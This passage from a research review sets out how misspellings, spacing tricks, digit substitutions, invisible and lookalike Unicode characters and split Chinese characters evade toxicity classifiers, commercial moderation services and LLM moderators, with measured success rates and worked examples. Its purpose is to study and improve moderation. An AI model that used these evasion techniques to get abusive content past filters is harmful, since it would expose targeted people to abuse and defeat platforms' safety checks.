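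These gains are probably larger than a site could expect, because the same program produced the edits for training and testing. Eger and Benz compared this case with training on different edits. In toxicity detection, training on the edit used in the test restored an average of 12 percentage points of RoBERTa's original score. Training on a mixture of all the other edits restored 9 points, and training on a single different edit restored 7. In labelling parts of speech, the corresponding gains were 16, 4 and 1. A toxicity detector may therefore benefit from misspelled training text even if people later disguise words differently.

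Training did almost nothing for word-level models when spaces were removed, which is the exception in the table. A word-level model treats each spaceless tweet as one long word, so training on an altered copy helps only if somebody posts exactly the same tweet again. Character-level models recovered completely because they could still learn from the letters. For typos, training cut the largest loss among the word-level models from 0.49 to 0.09, which left them at most 0.05 behind the character-level models.

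## Misspellings people write and how well readers cope

Most of the laboratory edits described so far came from rules that researchers wrote. People who misspell on purpose follow no fixed rules, but unlike a program, they need someone to understand the result. How far the laboratory findings apply to real comments therefore depends on which misspellings people write and how well readers understand them.

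### Collecting spellings from real comments

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used their system, ANTHRO, to search 18.3 million texts for alternative spellings, and it found over 600,000 spellings. More than two-thirds of the texts were hateful comments from online news sites, and the rest included Wikipedia discussions, Reddit posts, tweets and search queries.

ANTHRO relies on the idea that a respelled word usually still sounds like the original. It extends Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound alike. For example, "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version also treats lookalikes such as "@" and "a" as the same character, and it can keep more than one opening letter. When it keeps two, "democrats"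 and "demokRATs" both become DE5263, and "dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630.

Unrelated words can share a code, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance. For a word w it returns the set

G(w) = {v : S(v, k) = S(w, k) and Lev(v, w) ≤ d},

where S is the sound code with the first k + 1 letters kept, Lev is the edit distance, and d is the largest distance allowed. If capitals are ignored, "demokRATs" is one edit from "democrats", while "dirrrty" is two from "dirty". A higher k or a lower d produces fewer false matches but misses more of the real variants.

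The 600,000 spellings include slips, jokes, different capitalisations of the same letters, and some entirely different words. For example, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that ANTHRO treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other. The total is also not a count of attempts to dodge a filter, because ANTHRO does not identify why somebody wrote a word in a certain way.

### How realistic machine-made misspellings are

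Le and colleagues used ANTHRO and three earlier programs to generate misspellings of offensive words, then checked how many of those misspellings people had written on Reddit and in news comments. Of the earlier programs, TextBugger mostly imitates typing errors, while VIPER and DeepWordBug replace letters with accented or lookalike characters. The Reddit check covered five words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. The news check covered more than 3,000 words and 34 million comments.

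| Source of spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (52%) | 11,000 of 152,000 (7%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3%) | 25 of 19,000 (0.1%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 (0%) | 51 of 19,000 (0.3%) |
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82%) | 16,000 of 29,000 (56%) |

TextBugger's 7% is low partly because it generates so many spellings. It produced about 11,000 that people had used, not far below ANTHRO's 16,000, but also about 140,000 that nobody in this collection had written. A random sample of TextBugger's output would therefore test a detector mostly on spellings that are rare or don't occur at all. The accented and lookalike letters were rarer still, although similar characters were among the most damaging to RoBERTa in Eger and Benz's tests.

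Le and colleagues showed people an original text and two altered versions, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and asked which version kept the meaning better and which a person was more likely to have written. People tended to choose ANTHRO on both questions. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone chose ANTHRO, crowd workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human authorship, while professional annotators averaged 0.75 and 0.70. The tests were small, with about 40 to 50 data points each.

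The participants preferred spellings that kept the sound of the word, looked like genuine typos, or were familiar from Reddit and YouTube. They accepted "gaarbage" for "garbage" but not "garage", which is a different word, and they found "ewited" an unlikely way to write "edited".

Ye and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge spellings in whole sentences. They started with about 132,000 cleaned comments from the Civil Comments collection and used a BERT detector to find the word that mattered most to each comment's toxicity score. A program then replaced that word with a spelling from ANTHRO, producing 2,120 altered sentences. Five workers assessed each one. Discarding the sentences in which workers could not locate the altered word left 1,707, of which the workers approved 1,339 (78%).

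Workers accepted 89% of the spellings that used capitals to highlight another word, as in "repubLIEcan". But they rejected more than 30% of those that dropped letters or replaced them with symbols, probably because such edits remove some clues to the original word.

The workers saw the correctly spelled sentence beside the altered one, so their approval shows that a spelling is a believable substitute for a word they already knew. Judging that is easier than working out the word without help. The question also combined two criteria, describing a good substitute as one that kept a similar meaning or sound and could get past a hate-speech detector.

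### How detectors handle real spellings

Real spellings fooled detectors about as often as the best machine-made ones. Le and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on three collections of toxic, hateful or bullying comments. They drew 200 texts from each collection, repeated the draw three times, and let a program try different spellings of the most important words until the detector changed its decision. They also ran the test after cleaning the text, which meant removing accents, converting lookalike characters and applying a neural spelling corrector. The table gives the share of correctly detected texts that the program turned into misses, averaged over the three collections:

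| Source of spellings | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, cleaned text | RoBERTa, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |

VIPER's edits hardly affected this version of BERT because it strips accents before processing text. The same edits made RoBERTa, which keeps accents, fail completely. Cleaning the text solved nearly all of that problem, but it helped much less with misspellings people had written, which vary too much for a corrector that has learned a limited range of errors.

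People wrote ANTHRO's spellings, but a program chose the one most harmful to the classifier for each word, so the success rates are close to a worst case. Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic texts in which they replaced words at random with ANTHRO's spellings. They report that its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of the words replaced, and to 0.82 with half. Because all the texts were toxic, "precision" here is presumably the share that Perspective detected. The figure fell to 0.12 when a program searched both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings for the most harmful ones.

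Perspective's performance dropped more on the NoisyHate sentences, in which only one word was changed. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 81.4% of the 1,339 sentences when they were spelled correctly and 67.2% when they were altered, so it missed about 190 more. It was still the best model on the altered sentences, followed by BERT with 55.7%. On the correctly spelled sentences, it was the worst, and a RoBERTa model was the best with 91.5%.

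Perspective lost 14 points here from one altered word, compared with 5 points in the other test, where a quarter of the words were altered at random. The texts differed, and Jigsaw may have updated Perspective between the tests, but the contrast fits the earlier point that a misspelling does the most harm when it is in the word that makes a comment toxic. Most sites use thresholds well above 0.5, so their losses could be larger or smaller.

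In both tests, a program inserted the misspellings into comments written by other people. These tests are more realistic than tests with invented spellings, but they cannot show how well detectors handle whole comments by people trying to avoid moderation, because those people also choose their other words with moderation in mind.

### Respelling after a ban or a block

Around April 2012, Instagram began to ban or restrict hashtags that promoted eating disorders. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) collected 6.5 million posts made by the pro-eating-disorder community between January 2011 and November 2014. It identified 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or restricted, along with 672 variants of them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) then analysed the 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of these tags.

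After the ban, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13 percentage points. The spellings also moved further from the originals over time, with the strongest growth at edit distances of 3 and 4. Stewart and colleagues compared this with 4,043 tweets from the same period, because Twitter had not restricted the hashtags:

| | Instagram | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one variant | 51.9% | 15.0% |
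| Change after Instagram's ban | 13.1 points | 3.4 points (not statistically significant) |

Only 23 of the 608 tweets with a variant contained one that was more than a single edit from the original.

The percentages overstate how much people misspelled, because the most common variants at an edit distance of 1 included "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which are ordinary words with a different ending or the space removed. Stewart and colleagues used the same list for both sites, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between the sites. The ban is the most probable cause of the change, given the timing and the comparison with Twitter, but this evidence can't establish why any particular person chose a spelling.

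New members used the most heavily altered spellings and tended to return to standard ones later. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a hashtag of their own. Some apparent newcomers may have been earlier members who opened new accounts after Instagram closed their old ones.

It is harder to tell whether respelling worked. Posts with more heavily altered hashtags received slightly more likes, though not more comments, so at least some respelled posts stayed up and found readers. But the researchers collected the posts in late 2014, and any that Instagram had already deleted would be missing, so nobody can calculate from this sample how much respelling improved a post's chances of staying up.

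Roblox's chat filter replaces forbidden words with hash signs, and players see the result immediately. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and extracted 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 players. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%. They also read 12,612 messages by 94 players whose messages the filter had blocked before.

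Some of these players sent a blocked word again in a different spelling. Respelling a word right after it was blocked is strong evidence that the player meant to evade the filter. The recordings show the chat after filtering, so any respelling that appears on the screen got past the filter. Players also reworded messages, used code words or split a message over several lines. Splitting was the most frequent response in the messages that Kaushik and Hasan reviewed.

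Kaushik and Hasan don't report how often respelling succeeded. Their 94 players are also unusual, because they selected people with at least seven masked messages. Many Roblox players are children who make innocent spelling mistakes, and the software that read the messages from the video also made some errors. An odd spelling is therefore good evidence of evasion only when it closely follows a block.

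### Harmless reasons for unusual spelling

People also change spellings for reasons unrelated to moderation. In their guidelines for annotators, Ye and colleagues mention emphasis, as in "brooooooo", and memes such as "repubLIEcan". Gamers and bulletin-board users were replacing letters with digits long before automated moderation became common, partly to mock newcomers. People shortened words in text messages because space was limited and typing was slow.

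Other people misspell words to get harmless posts past a filter. In an interview with Yates of the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun describes "linguistic self-censorship" on TikTok, which sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sexuality. Calhoun says this mostly affects people who are already marginalised.

Nineteen TikTok creators explained in interviews in June and July 2022 why they deliberately misspell words. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, sexual assault and gay life, and they wrote words such as "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bian" for "lesbian". Most believed that TikTok checks captions, hashtags and on-screen text for certain words. One had written "harassment" in an educational video about sexual assault, and TikTok removed the video for harassment or bullying. The same creator had no such trouble when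 disguising the word.

These accounts are better evidence of why creators disguised words than of whether it worked. The creators could not see how TikTok makes its decisions, so a video with a disguised word might have stayed up without the disguise. They disagreed about which words needed disguising, and one who discussed abortion openly was surprised that others avoided the word. The interviewers sought out people who used such spellings, so the interviews cannot show how common the habit is.

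Any benefit from deliberate misspelling may be brief. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of the practice, says in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* that TikTok soon starts to recognize spellings like "B00BS", and people then switch to new codes, images or gestures.

A filter that treated every disguised word as a sign of abuse would flag some posts by people describing abuse they have suffered. Someone who writes "seggs" expects a filter to block "sex", but a moderator needs the rest of the post to tell whether it is a threat, an advertisement or advice on contraception.

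### What readers can undo

Belinkov and Bisk's scrambled German sentence comes from an internet joke that also exists in English. According to the English version, which is written in jumbled letters, research at Cambridge University found that the order of letters within a word is unimportant. Cambridge had done no such research, and letter order does matter.

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much slower people read when letters in some words had changed places:

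| Position of the moved letters | Words read per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None moved | 255 | – |
| Middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | 163 | 36% |

The readers understood the sentences well, though some reported words they could not identify. On its page about the joke, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes the 11% loss as small and says people often fail to notice such misspellings. Many laboratory programs swap letters in the middle of a word and leave the first and last in place, which is the easiest of these conditions for human readers. The same kind of edit ruined the output of small translation models, so the models handled it far worse than people did.

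Replacing letters generally slows readers more than moving them does, except when the replacements are digits that resemble the letters. Kaushik and Hasan cite earlier reading research which found that people recognise words written with such digits with little extra effort.

Edit distance is a poor measure of how readable a misspelling is. "Stuppppid" is three edits from "stupid" but still clear, while "garage" is one edit from "garbage" and means something else. Context helps readers because the rest of a sentence often leaves only one plausible word. Familiarity also helps, so members of a group that has used a spelling for months can read it when outsiders cannot.

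A misspelled insult that gets past a filter still fails if readers can't work out the original word, which limits evasion. If a share p of altered posts gets past the filter and a share r of readers understands them, the message reaches p × r of its possible readers. For example, a light edit that passes 30% of the time and that 95% of readers understand reaches about 29% of them, while a heavy edit that passes 90% of the time but that only 20% understand reaches 18%.

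*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) found that language models could usually recover respelled words but often failed to recover code words. The study did not test human readers.

The limit also matters for judging laboratory tests. Hardly a word was intact in the most heavily disguised comments that Lees and colleagues used, so a detector that misses an insult in them may be doing no worse than a person would. The news items that Ebrahimi and colleagues altered are more informative, because people could still classify them almost as well as the originals.

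### How common deliberate misspelling is

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of harmful posts that contain a deliberate misspelling. The Instagram figure of 51.9% comes closest, but it applies to one community under a ban, counts some ordinary words as variants, and covers only posts with a restricted hashtag or one of its known variants. The Twitter figure of 15.0% has most of the same problems, and because Twitter had no ban, many of those spellings were probably accidental or harmless.

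On Roblox, most of the examples of profanity that stayed visible were altered or abbreviated. This is weak evidence of how often players disguise their swearing, because a filter that removes correctly spelled swear words will leave mostly altered ones behind, even if very few players alter anything.

Deliberate misspellings are hard to count because researchers tend to miss the same ones that filters miss. Chancellor and colleagues found variants by searching for patterns based on known hashtags, so they would have missed any spelling that fitted none of the patterns. To get a reliable figure, people would have to read every post in a random sample taken before moderation and judge which misspellings were deliberate, but outsiders rarely have access to posts that a site has removed.

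Without that figure, nobody can convert a laboratory result into a number of missed comments. Suppose a detector catches 80% of toxic comments in ordinary spelling and 50% of disguised ones. If a share s of toxic comments is disguised, its overall recall is

0.80 × (1 − s) + 0.50 × s = 0.80 − 0.30s.

If 2% of toxic comments are disguised, recall is 79.4%, so little lower than with no disguised comments that the site's operators would hardly notice, but it falls to 65% if half are disguised.

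## Tests of moderation services in use

Researchers built or retrained most of the detectors described so far, so they knew how those detectors worked and could test them freely. Outsiders can run only black-box tests on a commercial service. Most of these tests have been on Perspective.

### Nine phrases, scored in 2017 and 2018

In early 2017, anyone could type a sentence into Jigsaw's new demonstration website and see its toxicity score. For *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the insulting words in nine of the site's sample phrases by hand on 24 February. They doubled or swapped letters, put a dot inside a word, or spaced the letters out. Gröndahl and colleagues rescored the same phrases in 2018 and also tried their combined edit, which removes the spaces and adds "love".

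| Altered words | 2017: original | 2017: altered | 2018: original | 2018: altered | 2018: no spaces, "love" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
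| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues made small edits to insults, and the average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.85 to 0.14. This shows that such edits could hide an insult from Perspective, but not how often they would. The researchers assumed that a person would keep trying edits until the score dropped, and they did not report how many attempts failed.

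They also observed that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words, though they gave no figures. In laboratory tests, too, random edits did less harm than edits found by searching. They found that an alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so a person would not have to search again for each comment.

In another test, they added "not" to each phrase without changing the spelling. A sentence containing "They're not stupid" still scored 0.74, and all nine negated phrases scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Negating the insults lowered the average score by about 0.09, while misspelling them lowered it by about 0.72. The score evidently depended much more on whether Perspective recognised an insulting word than on what the sentence meant. Gröndahl and colleagues saw the same thing in 2018, when adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its score from 0.02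 to 0.77.

Hosseini and colleagues describe how Google and Jigsaw collected Perspective's training data, but not what kind of model it was. They observed that most misspelled and random words got the same score, 34%, when scored on their own. A word-level model would do this if it mapped all of them to one "unknown" symbol, whereas a character-level model would normally give different strings different scores. However, Perspective was robust to random misspellings, and a model that treated every misspelling as unknown should not have been. These findings don't settle which kind of model Perspective used, so the 2017 results aren't evidence for or against character-level models.

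By 2018 most of the altered phrases scored far higher. A site using the earlier example thresholds of 0.9 for removal and 0.7 for review would have left all nine altered phrases up in 2017. In 2018 it would have removed two, sent four to a moderator and left three up.

Perspective had improved more on doubled and swapped letters than on dots. "Idiiot" barely lowered the score, and "stuipd" lowered it by 0.06, but the five phrases altered only with dots scored between 0.38 and 0.79. People often double or swap letters by accident, so if the detector was retrained on more comments, they would contain many such errors and few words with dots inside them. Jigsaw might also have trained Perspective on the nine published examples, in which case the retest would overstate the improvement.

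The combined edit still brought every phrase below 0.40, the upper limit of the range that Perspective labelled unlikely to be toxic. Eight of the nine scores were either 0.35 or 0.37, although the phrases contain different insults. Perspective probably did not detect the insults and scored the word "love" next to a long unrecognized string.

### Edits learned from another detector

HotFlip needs a model's internal parameters, which Jigsaw did not publish. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tried to get around this by finding the edits on their own detector, a character-level network trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released for a competition. The network's AUC-ROC of 0.965 was comparable to those of the top entries.

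They then ran HotFlip on this detector, replacing one character at a time in each toxic comment until its score fell below 0.15. They used every replacement to train another network to predict, from the text alone, which character to change and what to change it to. The best version, trained on 46,000 of these examples, needed an average of about 5 replacements to get a comment past their detector, compared with 56 for random replacements. It was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip searches that needed about as many replacements. Roughly 15% of the comments consist mostly of repeated swearing, which raises these averages. For the rest, the network needed fewer than two replacements on average, compared with about 25 for random replacements.

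Gil and colleagues picked 136 toxic comments at random, altered them until their own detector's score fell below 0.5, and then ran the altered comments through Perspective. Perspective's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, after about five replacements per comment. The researchers treated scores above 0.7 as toxic, and 42% of the comments no longer met that threshold. Some of these landed in the "uncertain" range between 0.3 and 0.7, where a cautious site might still send them to a moderator. With 136 comments, the sampling error on the 42% figure is about 8 percentage points either way.

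The network never used Perspective's scores to choose its edits, so the result is evidence that edits found on one detector can work on another. The evidence would be stronger if Gil and colleagues had also tested Perspective on comments with five random replacements, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the choice of edits and how much from simply having five wrong letters.

They also asked people whether the comments were toxic, using edits from another version of the network. The annotators judged 89.8% of the original toxic comments and 87.6% of the altered ones to be toxic, but they may not have been able to read every altered word. In one example, "to be driven away and die" became "to be driven away and dke", and its score fell from 0.82 to 0.32. Someone who can't work out "dke" may still find the rest hostile.

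### Five spelling tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) can show which kinds of misspelling a service handles best, which the nine phrases and the 136 comments cannot. It contains 3,728 short sentences, divided into 29 tests that each cover one ability. Trained annotators checked the sentences, and at least four out of five agreed with the label of every sentence kept. Five of the tests cover spelling, with 760 sentences in total, all of them hateful.

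Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on Perspective in December 2020 and on SiftNinja, a moderation service from the company Two Hat, in January 2021. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they trained BERT on two collections of tweets, including Gröndahl's collection A. The table gives the share of hateful sentences that each system caught. The last two rows combine their results for individual tests.

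| Test | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped ("haet") | 70% | 59% | 89% | 11% |
| Letter missing ("cancr") | 59% | 48% | 74% | 0% |
| Space missing ("Deathto") | 68% | 51% | 80% | 14% |
| Letters spaced out ("k i l l") | 44% | 38% | 74% | 23% |
| Digits for letters ("sh1t") | 48% | 44% | 68% | 16% |
| All five spelling tests | 57% | 47% | 76% | 13% |
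| The 13 other tests of hateful text | 83% | 73% | 95% | 7% |

Perspective caught about three-quarters of the misspelled sentences and almost all of the others. The gap was 19 percentage points for Perspective and about 26 for each BERT model. The spelling tests and the other tests contain different sentences, so part of each gap may not be due to spelling.

SiftNinja labelled nearly every sentence harmless. It caught few of the misspelled sentences and even fewer of the correctly spelled ones. Without the correctly spelled sentences as a baseline, readers might wrongly conclude that misspelling caused the low catch rate.

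Perspective wrongly flagged 52% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, which were written to resemble the hateful ones. It correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Hosseini and colleagues had noticed the same problem with negation in 2017, almost four years earlier.

This makes the 76% harder to interpret. None of the spelling tests contains harmless text, and in the published examples the targeted group's name is spelled normally. Perspective may have recognised "haet" as "hate", or it may tend to flag hostile-looking sentences that name a group. Testing it on misspelled harmless sentences would help to distinguish between these explanations.

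Röttger and colleagues warn that a good test result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness on the sentences tested. The model may still fail on other misspellings of the same kind.

### Edits that readers cannot see

Heavy misspelling loses a writer some readers, but certain changes to the stored text alter what a detector receives without changing what a person sees. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds, all of which use Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. They rely on characters that take up no space on the screen, letters from different alphabets that look the same, control characters that change the order in which text appears, and control characters that delete a neighbouring character.

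The first test used an open-source toxicity classifier from IBM and 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions. A program made up to five edits to each sentence, using the classifier's scores to choose them. Lookalike characters, reorderings and deletions lowered the classifier's performance by up to 75%. In one published example, a toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2% although the sentence looked the same. Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, most likely because its tokenizer ignores them.

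Boucher and colleagues repeated the experiment on Perspective with 50 sentences. They report that the damage from lookalikes, reorderings and deletions increased with the number of edits in every system they tested. With 50 sentences, though, a measured success rate near 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

These tests send text directly to the service, which an ordinary commenter often can't do. For example, most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so a deletion edit usually has to be sent to the detector in encoded form. A site's own software may also strip unusual characters before sending text for scoring. Sites therefore don't always share the weaknesses of the service they use.

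Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, concentrated on invisible characters and used a much larger sample of 1,094 hateful tweets. They put the characters inside words that a sentiment program had marked as negative, either one in the middle of the word or one between every two letters. Of 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, including translators and sentiment analysers, 11 gave different results for the altered tweets, and 8 of these were strongly affected. The two toxicity detectors were among the more resistant:

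| Median score | Unaltered | One per word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Pajola and Conti call both services highly resistant, but how well they resist in practice depends on the threshold a site sets. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective would still catch more than half of the altered tweets. At 0.9, it would catch more than half of the originals but fewer than half of the altered ones, even when each negative word contained only one invisible character.

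They also trained six sentiment classifiers of their own, which show how much depends on what a model does with characters it doesn't know. The figures are the share of negative tweets that each classifier called positive:

| Classifier | Unlisted units | Unaltered | One per word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level network | ignored | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Character-level network | mapped to "unknown" | 8% | 13% | 21% |
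| Word-level network | ignored | 7% | 38% | 37% |
| Word-level network | mapped to "unknown" | 6% | 37% | 37% |
| Character runs, linear model | not applicable | 12% | 22% | 30% |
| Word runs, linear model | not applicable | 15% | 21% | 27% |

When an invisible character was inserted into a word, the word-level networks lost the whole word, as they do with other misspellings. A character-level network that skips the unfamiliar character still processes the same letters as before, so the character-level networks had a clear advantage. The linear models, which count runs of characters or words, showed no such difference between the character and word versions, because an invisible character breaks up the runs around it much as a dot does.

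### How often misspelling explains a miss

These tests all start from an altered text, but Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, examined hateful texts that services had missed and looked for the reasons. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries, drawn from four existing collections of English text, to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They did not test misspellings separately, but two of the researchers read a sample of 1,086 missed texts and assigned each a probable cause.

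| Cause, as a share of misses | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling, spacing or digits | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar way of naming a group | 15% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

Misspelling accounts for about 15 of the 1,086 misses, far fewer than implicit hate, such as a stereotype or a sarcastic remark without a slur. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of mostly implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and OpenAI's service missed 33%. A person who wants to insult a group undetected may therefore have little need to misspell anything.

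The share of misses explained by misspelling depends partly on how many misspelled texts the collections contain, so a small share doesn't mean that the services cope well with misspellings. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hateful texts are misspelled, and a service misses all 10 along with 300 of the other 990. Misspelling then explains only about 3% of its misses, which matches the highest figure in the table. The sample came from ToxiGen and a collection of human-written posts, and neither was assembled to represent people trying to evade a filter.

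The categories may also overlap. A respelled name for a group could count as a misspelling or as an unfamiliar way of naming the group, and the second category was much more common. When the two readers classified the same misses independently, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Hartmann and colleagues also collected the companies' descriptions of their models, and they list Perspective's model as based on multilingual BERT, which reads subwords. The tests of Perspective between 2017 and 2024 are therefore not repeated tests of one character-level system.

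### Retraining without notice

The 2018 retest showed that a published result about Perspective could be out of date within about a year. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the scores of unchanged text could change.

They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers use it to test whether language models produce toxic text when given the beginning of a sentence, known as the prompt. Its makers had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023:

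| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts that Perspective scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Perspective had begun to give this kind of text lower scores in general. If only the scores for difficult cases had changed, more prompts would have moved in both directions. Jigsaw's launch of a byte-level detector in December 2021 can't explain the change, because it didn't alter the English service.

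No one had altered these sentences. If a researcher had scored the originals in 2020 and misspelled copies in 2023, nearly half of the toxic prompts would have appeared to escape detection even if the misspellings had no effect.

The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models, adding new ones over time. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking from least to most toxic. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

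Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the largest recent changes. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* by Hartmann and colleagues, users also could not keep using a particular version and had no list of changes. In 2024, neither Amazon nor Microsoft published a date or version for the model behind its moderation service.

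Scores are sometimes stable, however. Hartmann's team ran most of the experiments in *Lost in Moderation* twice, in the spring and summer of 2024, and got consistent results.

The 2017 demonstration site let visitors say whether they agreed with a score. Hosseini and colleagues warned that if Jigsaw retrained Perspective on this feedback, people could teach it that certain insults were harmless, but they did not test this.

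Testers can avoid some of these problems by scoring the original and misspelled versions of a text on the same day. In 2018 the phrase with "idiiot" scored 0.94 and its original 0.95, so the doubled letter lowered the score by 0.01 on that date, regardless of any changes to the model since 2017. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and rescoring a fixed set of texts with each new test. If the scores for the fixed set have changed, the model has changed and the older results need repeating. Testers can do this with Perspective only until the service closes at the end of 2026.

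## Matched-pair tests of large language models as moderators

A large language model can moderate comments without special training. The operator gives it the rules and a comment in a prompt and asks for a label such as "abusive" or "benign". The best models translate misspelled text well, so they may also recognise misspelled abuse. Most published tests of this are in Chinese, where writers can disguise a word in ways that English spelling doesn't allow.

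### Counting the decisions that survive

Suppose a model in a matched-pair test labels 80 of 100 comments correctly as written and 70 correctly after an alteration. Accuracy has dropped by 10 points, but more than 10 decisions may have changed. The model might have got 20 of the original 80 wrong and 10 others newly right. The share of correct decisions that survived is

(decisions correct both before and after) / (decisions correct before),

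which in this case is 60/80, or 75%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *SinoGlyphBench* on 980 items from three collections of Chinese text. They labelled each item hostile if it attacks a social group, abusive if it attacks somebody for other reasons, benign if it does neither, and context-dependent if it is too unclear for the other three labels. Hostile and abusive items count as harmful.

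Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts. For example, 加 ("add") contains 力 and 口. One kind of alteration splits the character into 力口. The other replaces parts with lookalikes from different scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. Both look nearly the same as the original to a reader, but the computer receives different characters.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made 176,916 paired comparisons. After the alterations, the share of harmful comments that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other comments that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Greater leniency alone would have reduced false alarms, so stricter instructions alone would not solve the problem.

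| Alteration | Accuracy lost (points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 5.0 | 75.7% |
| Key words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Background only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Key words and background | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| Characters split | 4.4 | 76.8% |
| Lookalikes | 5.6 | 74.6% |

Even on unaltered text, the models matched the reference label in only about 50% of cases. They matched it for 89% of benign comments but only 30% of abusive ones. Part of the problem is that people also disagreed about the labels. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 items and reached a kappa of only 0.33, and the team settled their differences afterwards.

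Out of every 100 comparisons, the models were right about 50 times before the alteration. The alteration made about 12 of those decisions wrong and corrected about 7 others, for a net loss of 5.

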